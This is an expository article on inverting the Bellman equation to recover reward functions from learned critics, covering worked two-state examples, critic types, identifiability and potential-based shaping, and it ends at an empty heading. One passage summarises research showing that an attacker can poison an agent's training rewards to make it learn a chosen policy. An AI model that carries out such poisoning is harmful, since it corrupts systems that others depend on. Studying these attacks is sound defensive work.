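# Recovering reward functions by inverting the Bellman equation on learned Q-functions

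## Rewards, values and critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a numerical score for each of its actions. Many such agents learn a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. The Bellman equation relates the reward to the Q-function, so one can in principle compute either from the other. Reinforcement learning usually goes from the reward to the Q-function, but some researchers work back from a learned Q-function to the reward, either to find out what an agent's training rewarded or to reuse a task's reward in a new environment.

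### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it using five parts. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions, where a state s describes the present situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. The dynamics P(s′|s,a), also called the transition model, give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s,a) is the immediate score for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

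A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Discounting by γ is like giving the interaction a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step (Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so with γ = 0.9 the agent can expect about ten steps.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

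A world with two states, s1 and s2, illustrates these definitions. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each step in s1 and 1 for each step in s2, whatever action it takes. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, "go" moves it from s1 to s2, and "back" moves it from s2 to s1. The environment is deterministic, and γ = 0.9.

The best plan is to reach s2 and remain there. An agent that stays in s2 forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so V(s2) = 10. From s1 the agent should go, which pays 0 now and puts it in s2 one step later, so V(s1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Q-values follow, each one the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state:

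- Q(s1,stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1
- Q(s1,go) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Q(s2,stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- Q(s2,back) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1

Both actions in s1 give zero reward, yet their Q-values are 8.1 and 9. These values come almost entirely from s2. Staying in s1 has nearly as high a Q-value as leaving because it only delays leaving by one step.

### Three Bellman equations

The arithmetic above used one relation four times:

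Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

where the expectation runs over the next states that the dynamics allow. This is the Bellman equation. It comes in three versions, which differ only in how they compute V from Q.

For any fixed policy π, V(s) is the average of the Q-values under that policy, V(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a), summed over actions. For optimal behaviour, V(s) is the Q-value of the best available action, V(s) = max Q(s,a). Chen and colleagues show that each of these equations has exactly one solution, because applying the equation once to any two candidate Q-functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. For the same reason, value iteration works in worlds too large to solve by inspection. It starts from any guess and applies the optimal equation repeatedly. In the two-state example, a guess of zero everywhere gives V(s2) = 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and comes within 0.1 of the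 true value after 44 rounds.

The soft Bellman equation describes an agent that earns a bonus for randomness on top of its reward. The bonus in each state is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which for two actions runs from 0 for a fixed choice to log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a coin toss. A "temperature" sets the weight of the bonus; here it is 1. In each state the agent then picks the action probabilities that maximise expected Q plus entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works out the maximum: the best probabilities are proportional to exp Q(s,a), and the value they achieve is

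V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the largest Q-value and at most that value plus the log of the number of actions. This equation also has a single solution, by the same shrinking argument.

In the two-state example, both actions in s2 earn a reward of 1, so the soft V(s2) is V(s1) + 1. Substituting this gives V(s1) = 10 × log(1 + e^0.9) ≈ 12.41. The soft agent moves from s1 to s2 with probability 0.71 and from s2 back to s1 with probability 0.29. Its values are higher than the optimal ones, even though it collects less reward, because they include the entropy bonus. The table compares the three solutions, where the fixed policy chooses each action with probability 0.5.

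| Solution | V(s1) | V(s2) | Q(s1,stay) | Q(s1,go) | Q(s2,stay) | Q(s2,back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy (coin toss) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.05 | 4.95 | 5.95 | 5.05 |
| Optimal | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Soft, temperature 1 | 12.41 | 13.41 | 11.17 | 12.07 | 13.07 | 12.17 |

All three rows come from the same reward function. To recover it from a set of Q-values, an analyst has to know which equation those values satisfy, which depends on how the agent learned them.

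### Which agents have which critic

A critic is an agent's learned approximation of a Q-function or value function. Actor-critic methods pair it with a separate policy, the actor, and use the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* sorts the classic algorithms by what they learn. SARSA updates each Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the action the agent takes next, so it learns the Q-function of its current policy. Q-learning uses the Q-value of the best next action instead, so it learns the optimal Q-function, even from data generated by another policy. The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) learns only V, for its current policy. So does proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes PPO's critic as estimating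 the expected long-term return of the policy in the current state. Such a critic gives one number per state and doesn't score individual actions.

A soft critic learns values that include an entropy bonus. The main example is in Soft Actor-Critic, where, according to *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), the actor influences the critic through the soft value function. Soft Actor-Critic usually handles continuous actions such as motor torques, for which the log-sum-exp is intractable. It instead uses the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) under its own policy, which equals the soft value above once the policy is soft-optimal. A2C implementations commonly add an entropy term only to the actor's training loss, which does not make the critic soft because its target is still plain reward.

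Some agents have no critic. Value functions were once standard in reinforcement learning for language models, but *Le Critique* (2026) describes a shift towards methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses and estimates each one's advantage by comparing it with the others. This avoids training a second large model. The shift is incomplete and may not last. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO often matched or overtook it with larger ones. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed even larger batches to do so. *Le Critique* argues for better critics and proposes one that is given information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. Such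 a critic's values are not a function of the policy's observations alone, so anyone inverting it would have to account for the hidden information.

### Why the reward, when the critic is at hand

An agent with a good Q-function needs nothing else to choose actions in the environment where it learned, because it can take the action with the highest score. But a value mixes the reward with the dynamics, the policy and the discount. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single rewarded goal, where the optimal value of a position is γ^d and d is the shortest distance to the goal. At γ = 0.9, a position two steps from a goal worth 1 has a value of 0.81, as does a position one step from a goal worth 0.9. The value alone therefore doesn't determine the reward. Changing the discount also changes the values. In the two-state example,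 lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the optimal values from 9 and 10 to 1 and 2, although the reward is unchanged.

This mixing matters most when the environment changes. Suppose that, in s1 of the two-state world, "stay" now leads to s2 and "go" leaves the agent there. An agent that keeps using its old Q-values, 9 for "go" and 8.1 for "stay", will choose "go" forever and collect no reward. An agent that has the reward function and the new dynamics can solve the Bellman equation again and find the right action. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, made the general point that a reward function describes a task more compactly than a policy does and transfers better to new settings.

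Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider engineers who record expert drivers on a closed test track and want a policy for city streets, where the dynamics, the discount and the weight on randomness may all differ. Copying the drivers is enough for the track, but the streets require a new policy, which the engineers get by estimating the reward from the track data and optimising it under street conditions. This can fail if the estimate is wrong, and even a reward that fits one environment perfectly can still produce a poor policy in another. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work secured transfer by gathering demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics. Since demonstrations are expensive, their method chooses which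 dynamics to use for the next one.

Safety is another motive, separate from transfer. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues for examining reward functions directly to find safety failures, because a simplified stand-in may not capture them. The same reasoning applies, perhaps with more force, to a critic, because a flaw in the reward at one state affects the values of every state that leads there.

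### Inverse reinforcement learning and two kinds of Q-function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The 2000 paper describes two uses: teaching a machine a skill from examples, and working out what reward a natural system optimises. The data are records of states, actions and next states, without rewards. Economists face the same problem when they infer workers' utility from their choices between job offers, and Kang proves that the economists' standard model and the soft agent above lead to the same equations. The problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can produce the same optimal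 policy (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The soft model rules out zero reward in the two-state world, where a soft agent with no reward would choose each action with equal probability, but many other reward functions still fit the same behaviour.

The Q-function that an analyst inverts can be either a trained critic or a fitted Q-function. A trained critic is part of an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning on a reward the analyst cannot see. The analyst builds a fitted Q-function from demonstrations, often by a human, who has no critic to inspect. The two support different conclusions, even though both may be neural networks that take in a state and an action and output a number.

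A critic is trained on the hidden reward. If the critic is exact and the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount and the policy, the Bellman equation rearranges to r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], which determines the reward uniquely. The obstacles are the analyst's ignorance of those other quantities and the critic's training error. Letcher and colleagues use the same equation to solve for the dynamics instead. They take the Q-values of trained agents, assume that the rewards are known, and adjust a candidate transition model until it satisfies the equation. One generic reward function is enough to determine the dynamics in a finite, deterministic world, but in a stochastic one they need as many reward functions as there are states.

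Some methods fit a Q-function to behaviour and derive rewards from it. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) learn a single soft Q-function from expert demonstrations, which determines both a policy and a reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a probability distribution over Q-functions from demonstrations and converts it into a distribution over rewards. This approach is appealing partly because computing rewards from Q-values takes a single subtraction, whereas computing optimal Q-values from rewards requires a full run of Q-learning or value iteration.

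Behaviour, however, reveals only the differences between Q-values within a state. In the two-state world, an observer who sees the soft agent choose go in s1 with probability 0.71 can deduce that Q(s1,go) exceeds Q(s1,stay) by 0.9. But adding 5 to both Q-values in s2 would not change any action probability, so the observer cannot distinguish a soft V(s2) of 13.41 from one of 18.41. Behaviour therefore determines Q only up to an arbitrary function of the state. Each choice of that function implies a different reward, and these rewards are related by potential-based shaping.

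## The inverse Bellman operator

The Bellman equation splits a Q-value into the reward for the action itself and the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Subtracting the second part leaves the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The inverse Bellman operator is the map that applies this formula to every state and action, turning a whole Q-function into a whole reward function. In the two-state example, where the optimal values are V(s1) = 9 and V(s2) = 10, it gives:

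- r(s1,stay) = 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0
- r(s1,go) = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0
- r(s2,stay) = 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1
- r(s2,back) = 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1

These are the rewards that the example began with.

The calculation is local because the reward for an action depends only on that action's Q-value and on the Q-values in the states it can lead to. To recover rewards in one part of a large environment, an analyst therefore needs accurate Q-values only in that part and one step beyond it.

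### One Q-function, one reward

For a fixed policy π, the operator is a matrix multiplication. Write Q and r as columns with one number for each state-action pair. Let P^π be the square matrix whose entry in row (s,a) and column (s′,a′) is P(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ and that the policy then picks a′. Under the coin-toss policy, for instance, the row for (s1,go) has 0.5 in the columns for (s2,stay) and (s2,back) and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Q by this matrix gives the expected value of the next state, so

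r = (I − γP^π)Q

where I is the identity matrix. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) states the operator in this form. It is linear, so doubling every Q-value doubles every reward.

The inverse Bellman operator is also one-to-one. If two Q-functions gave the same reward, their difference D would satisfy D = γP^πD. Each row of P^π contains probabilities that sum to 1, so each entry of P^πD is a weighted average of the entries of D. The largest absolute value in D is therefore at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that value must be zero, and the two Q-functions are identical. Every reward function r also has a Q-function that maps to it, r + γP^πr + γ²(P^π)²r + …, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

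The formula gives only one reward function for each Q-function, and the proof shows that no two Q-functions share a reward function. Given the dynamics, the discount and the policy, the Q-function and the reward function therefore determine each other.

Garg and colleagues prove the same result for soft Q-functions, where the value of a state is the policy's average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) and the operator becomes r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π). The extra term doesn't depend on Q, so it cancels when we subtract one Q-function's reward from another's, and the same proof applies. The result doesn't require a finite world either. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that the fixed-policy operator is invertible on all bounded functions over a general state space, provided γ is below 1. At γ = 1, invertibility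 fails even in the two-state world, because adding 5 to every Q-value would leave every reward unchanged.

The correspondence holds for one policy at a time, because the same reward gives different Q-values under different policies. *Inverse Preference Learning* relies on this to train an agent from comparisons between behaviours. Such training usually begins by fitting a reward function to the comparisons, but the paper's method substitutes Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] for the reward in the loss and fits Q directly. The fitted Q changes each time the policy improves, but in the idealised case that the paper analyses, where a single reward fits the comparisons best, the reward implied by Q stays the same.

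### Which value to subtract

The right V to subtract is the one that the critic's training used.

| How the critic learned | Value of the next state to subtract | Separate knowledge of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA, or any evaluation of a fixed policy | Average of Q(s′,a) under the policy | Needed |
| Q-learning, DQN | Largest Q(s′,a) | Not needed |
| Soft Q-learning, temperature 1 | log Σ exp Q(s′,a) | Not needed |
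| Soft Actor-Critic, temperature 1 | Average of Q(s′,a) − log π(a∣s′) under the actor | Needed |

With the maximum or the log-sum-exp, the operator is no longer linear, but it is still one-to-one. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) proves this for the maximum, and Garg and colleagues prove it for the log-sum-exp with the same short argument. Each reward function has exactly one Q-function that solves the Bellman equation, and the formula maps that Q-function back to the reward. In these two cases, the analyst doesn't need to know the policy separately, because the Q-function determines it.

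If the analyst subtracts the wrong value, the recovered reward is off by γ times the expected gap between the right value and the one used. In the two-state example, the soft critic's Q-values are 11.17, 12.07, 13.07 and 12.17. If the analyst assumes ordinary Q-learning and subtracts the maximum, the recovered rewards are 0.31, 0.31, 1.31 and 1.31, each 0.31 too high. In a task that never ends, this error does little harm because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

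The error is constant here only because the gap between the two actions' Q-values happens to be 0.9 in both states. In general it varies, because the log-sum-exp is almost equal to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest, but exceeds it by the logarithm of the number of actions when they all tie. Subtracting the maximum from a soft critic therefore produces a spurious bonus for entering any state in which the agent had no strong preference. With 1,000 actions and γ = 0.9, the bonus can reach 6.2, far larger than true rewards of 0 and 1.

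Confusing a fixed policy with an optimal one can be worse. Suppose an agent in the two-state world always stays where it is, and its critic correctly evaluates that policy. The state values are V(s1) = 0 and V(s2) = 10, and the Q-values are 0 for staying in s1, 9 for going, 10 for staying in s2 and 1 for going back. Subtracting the policy's own discounted next-state values recovers the true rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Using the maximum Q-value in the next state instead, which is 9 in s1, gives −8.1, 0, 1 and −7.1. The analyst would report that the agent's designers had heavily penalised every action that ends in s1, when they had penalised nothing. The only warning is that these rewards make "go" the best action in s1, while the agent stays there.

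The problem is subtler in actor-critic methods for continuous actions, where the actor only approximates the softmax of the critic's Q-values. Garg and colleagues show that the soft value computed with the actor is lower than the log-sum-exp by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actor and the softmax policy. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. If the critic's training target used the actor, subtracting the log-sum-exp makes the recovered reward too low wherever the actor differs from the softmax. An analyst also needs to know the temperature τ, because the soft value is τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) when τ is not 1. These details are in the training code and can't be read from the critic's weights.

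### Readings from single transitions

The expectation over next states requires a model of the dynamics, which an analyst may not have. A log of what the agent did will contain actual next states, though, and for each recorded transition one can compute

Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

with the next state that occurred. Garg and colleagues recover rewards this way. Averaging over next states gives the right answer because Q(s,a) does not depend on s′. The average is Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], which is r(s,a). In a deterministic world a single transition is enough.

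In a stochastic world, individual readings can be misleading. If "go" in the two-state example works only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in s1, the optimal value of s1 drops to 8.78, which is also the Q-value of going. When the move succeeds, the reading is 8.78 − 9 = −0.22. When it fails, the reading is 8.78 − 0.9 × 8.78 = 0.88. The weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0, which matches the true reward, but individually the readings suggest a reward for failing. Each reading equals the true reward minus the discounted surprise in the next state's value, so it is lower when the agent lands in a better state than expected. The number of readings an analyst has to average depends on their noise, which belongs with the other errors of a learned critic.

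Garg and colleagues describe these readings as a reward r(s,a,s′) for each transition. This describes the formula accurately, but the number is not necessarily the reward that the environment gave on that transition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, when rewards may depend on the next state, a Q-function determines them only up to redistribution across next states. This holds for the Q-function of a fixed policy, the optimal Q-function and the soft Q-function. If "go" gave 1 on success and −4 on failure, its expected reward would still be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and every Q-value would be the same as before. The uniqueness result above therefore applies to r(s,a), the average over next states, and even a perfectly accurate critic of this form does not determine how the reward was divided between outcomes.

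### Critics that hold only state values

With a V-only critic, such as that of PPO or A2C, there is no Q(s,a) to start from. Averaging the Bellman equation over the policy's actions shows what remains available:

V(s) − γE[V(s′)] = Σ π(a|s) r(s,a)

Here the expectation is over the policy's actions as well as the dynamics, so the result is the average reward that the policy collects in state s. For the coin-toss agent, with values of 4.5 and 5.5, it is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 in s1 and 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 1 in s2. These averages are correct, but they would be the same if staying in s1 gave a reward of 1 and going gave −1, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the critic's two values.

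Computing V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for a single action, using the next state it leads to, gives r(s,a) − A(s,a), the reward minus the advantage. This equals the true reward only when the advantage is zero. With the optimal values of 9 and 10, the result for staying in s1 is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, although the true reward is 0, because staying is suboptimal and has an advantage of −0.9. The action that a deterministic policy takes has zero advantage, so a V-only critic gives the true reward for that action but little information about the rewards of other actions.

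To recover the reward of each action, the analyst also needs the advantage, which the value function V doesn't provide. For an agent that is soft-optimal at temperature 1, log π(a|s) is the advantage, and adding it to V(s) − γE[V(s′)] gives r(s,a). PPO agents don't generally satisfy that condition, even when an entropy term in the training loss keeps their actions random.

### Every Q-function has a reward

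The operator accepts any input. Take any bounded Q-function, whether or not it came from training, and define a reward by

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. By construction, Q satisfies the optimal Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal Q-function of the reward just defined.

The inverse Bellman operator works even on arbitrary Q-values. In the two-state world, let the Q-values be 3 for staying in s1, 7 for going to s2, 2 for staying in s2 and 5 for going back. The formula returns rewards of −3.3, 2.5, −2.5 and −1.3. Value iteration on those rewards recovers the original Q-values to any desired precision, and it would do the same for Q-values from an untrained network.

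The main logical limit of the method is that Bellman consistency is no evidence that the critic was accurate or that the analyst used the right dynamics and discount. The method recovers one reward for each Q-value, so there is always a reward that fits exactly. Recovering a reward, solving the task again and finding the original Q-values therefore checks only the arithmetic.

Checking the recovered reward requires information from outside the calculation. If the analyst knows that the reward depends only on the state, the recovered values of −3.3 and 2.5 for the two actions in s1 can't both be right. Another check is to compare the rewards recovered from critics for two different policies trained on the same reward. These should match, so a disagreement would prove that something is wrong.

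The soft version has the same property, which is a problem for Q-functions fitted to behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that one can take log π(a|s) as the reward. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the log-sum-exp of log π is log 1 = 0. The soft value is therefore zero everywhere, there is no future value to subtract, and log π is both the Q-function and the reward under any dynamics and any discount. For the soft agent in the two-state example, this reward is −1.24 for staying in s1, −0.34 for going to s2, −0.34 for staying in s2 and −1.24 for going back. It reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly but does not show that the original reward is higher in s2 than in s1.

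*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* studies an attacker who alters the rewards in an agent's training data to make it learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. The paper uses the one-to-one correspondence between Q-functions and reward functions to prove that such an attack is always feasible. The attacker can choose a Q-function that ranks the desired actions first and then compute the rewards that produce it.

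*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses the same construction to show that a tiny change in reward can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. It starts by changing the Q-function because changing the reward directly has complicated effects on the Q-function. Suppose two actions tie for best in some state. Xu adds a small amount ε to the Q-value of one, using a smooth bump that leaves the other's Q-value unchanged, then inverts the Bellman equation to find the corresponding reward. This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε in any entry. Yet for every positive ε, the raised action becomes the only optimal one in that state, so an agent that had chosen the other action must switch to remain optimal.

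The two-state world has such a tie if every action gives a reward of 1, since all four Q-values are then 10. Raising the Q-value of "go" in s1 to 10.01 gives rewards of 0.991, 1.01, 1 and 0.991, and "go" is now strictly better than "stay" in s1. For an agent that chooses uniformly among m tied actions, Xu finds that the policy jumps by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Xu applies the result to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where many answers may be equally good and a slight penalty for length, for example, can determine which one is best. An entropy bonus removes the jump but reduces the reward somewhat. The result also matters for recovered rewards, because even a reward that is correct to three decimal places may predict the wrong action where two actions nearly tie.

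### Where the operator came from

Control engineers used the idea before machine learning researchers did. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, trace inverse optimality to Kalman's 1964 work on stability. Later engineers designed a function that guaranteed a stable system, treated it as an optimal value function, and solved for the cost that made it optimal. They used no data and their goal was a good controller, so it didn't matter that they had in effect chosen the cost to fit the value function.

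Dvijotham and Todorov brought data into the procedure. In their class of problems the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays an unknown cost q(x) for being in state x, plus a known price for pushing the system away from its passive dynamics p(x′|x), the way it would move if left alone. Their algorithm first fits v, the expected future cost, to observed transitions. The cost then follows from an explicit formula, which for problems that end on reaching a terminal state is

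q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

This is an inverse Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. Fitting v first is efficient because the likelihood is convex in v and takes little compute to evaluate. Fitting q first requires solving the whole control problem again at every step, and on grid worlds with obstacles it took about 20 times as long to reach the same answer.

In this class, the behaviour uniquely determines the cost, which is not true of inverse reinforcement learning in general. The control cost is fixed in advance, so only one number per state is unknown. Ordinary Markov decision processes have to be approximated to fit this class, with no guarantee that the approximation is good. It worked well in the grid worlds, where the recovered policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it on the largest.

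Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) arrived at the operator through work on imitation learning, in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*. A simple way to copy an expert is to train a classifier that scores each action and ranks the expert's highest, but this ignores the dynamics. Piot and his colleagues observed that any such score function is the optimal Q-function of some reward, which they computed with what they called the inverse Bellman equation. Since every score function has a reward, they needed another criterion for choosing among them, so they assumed that the true reward is zero almost everywhere. Their method penalises the average size of q(s,a) − γ max q(s′,a′) over recorded transitions, where q is the score. This makes the classifier account for the dynamics without solving a decision process.

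Piot and colleagues generalised the point in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which shows that the "inverse optimal Bellman operator" is a one-to-one map between the solutions of the two problems. Garg and colleagues, including Geist, credit this paper and Dvijotham and Todorov's as forerunners. Their IQ-Learn method uses the soft value where Piot and colleagues used the maximum.

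## Potential-based shaping and the rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Potential-based shaping is a way of changing a reward function that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It starts from any function Φ of the state, the potential, and replaces the reward with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

so the agent pays Φ(s) for the state it is in and receives γΦ(s′) for the state that follows. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They wanted a safe way to speed up learning by rewarding progress. For an analyst who infers rewards from behaviour, their theorem means that every reward function has infinitely many variants that lead to the same actions.

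In the two-state example, suppose the designers want the agent to find s2 sooner and add a bonus of 2 for "go". The agent can then collect the bonus repeatedly by going back each time. Starting from s2, moving back and forth is worth 14.7 and staying is worth only 10, so staying is no longer optimal. A potential of 0 in s1 and 1 in s2 avoids this problem by adding 0.9 for going and subtracting 1 for going back. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and the two cancel over a round trip.

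### Why shaping leaves the policy unchanged

The same cancellation happens along any path. Each intermediate state's potential enters the discounted sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it takes its next action. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy's return from state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The value function becomes V − Φ and the Q-function becomes Q − Φ, so the advantage, Q − V, stays the same. In tasks that end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* requires Φ to be zero in terminal states. Otherwise the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) would depend on where and when the episode ended, which could change which policy is optimal.

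For a soft agent the proof is a short check. Let Q be the soft Q-function for r, with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), and consider the candidate Q′ = Q − Φ. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state lowers the log-sum-exp by exactly Φ(s), so V′ = V − Φ. Then

r′(s,a) + γE[V′(s′)]
= r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[Φ(s′)]
= Q(s,a) − Φ(s)
= Q′(s,a)

Q′ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward r′. That equation has only one solution, so Q′ is the soft Q-function of r′. The policy is exp(Q′ − V′), which equals exp(Q − V), so shaping leaves it unchanged.

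The table gives five reward functions for the two-state world. Under all five, a soft agent goes from s1 to s2 with probability 0.71 and from s2 to s1 with probability 0.29, and an agent without an entropy bonus goes to s2 and stays there.

| Φ(s1), Φ(s2) | s1, stay | s1, go | s2, stay | s2, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (true reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0, −5 | 0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
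| 9, 10 (optimal values) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 12.41, 13.41 (soft values) | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |

The row with Φ(s2) = −5 corresponds to the example in the first section, where an observer could not distinguish a soft V(s2) of 13.41 from one of 18.41. If the observer picks the wrong value, the largest recovered reward, 6, is for leaving s2, which the agent usually avoids.

If the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. In the two-state world, the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 1), in the table's order, and the shaped reward is (−0.9, 0, 0, −0.9). Both states now have the same pair of rewards, so the shaped reward no longer shows that s2 has a higher reward than s1, which is the fact that defines the task. An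 agent with this reward doesn't need to plan, since the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. Using the soft values instead gives log π, the reward from the previous section that fits any soft policy.

### The converse

Shaping is also the only way in which two rewards can produce the same soft-optimal policy, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay fixed. For a soft-optimal agent, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting this into the inverse Bellman operator gives

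r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Suppose that rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy, with soft values V₁ and V₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes log π and leaves

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = [V₂(s) − V₁(s)] − γE[V₂(s′) − V₁(s′)]

This is shaping with potential Φ = V₁ − V₂. Kang writes the potential with the opposite sign and credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for discrete choice models. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for soft agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

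Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 also covers existence. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its soft value:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Setting v = 0 gives the previous section's reward, log π. Adding v(s) to every log π(a|s) changes the soft value from 0 to v(s) and leaves the policy unchanged. The formula applies the inverse Bellman operator to the resulting Q-function, so it gives the only reward with this policy and value function. Since v was arbitrary, even a perfect record of the agent's choices contains no information about its value function.

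Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n values remain free, one for each state. The two-state world has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two values free. With more actions per state, the policy determines a larger share of the reward, but n values still remain free.

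An analyst can fill in these values without noticing. Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, usually assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this assumption with the soft agent's policy and conclude that it is like assuming a constant value function. In effect, such methods explain each choice by its immediate reward alone, as if the demonstrator were short-sighted.

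Behaviour does determine some facts about the reward. By the cancellation above, shaping changes the discounted reward of an n-step path by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the path's start, end and length. If two paths share all three, the difference between their discounted rewards is therefore the same for every reward that fits the policy. The two ways to get from s1 to s2 in exactly two steps are "go" then "stay" and "stay" then "go", and the first earns 0.9 more under each of the five rewards in the table. We can therefore infer from the soft policy that arriving early is worth 0.9 more than arriving late, but not whether the extra reward comes from entering s2 or from being there.

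The shaping term can also be a reward function on its own. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping terms are exactly the rewards under which every action has zero advantage, whatever policy the agent follows. For Φ = (0, −5) the term is (0, −4.5, 0.5, 5). An agent that starts in s2 collects a discounted total of 5 if it stays forever, and also 5 if it leaves immediately and never returns. Since the agent's choices don't change its total under this reward, its behaviour could not reveal that the designers had added it.

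### What the level of a critic adds

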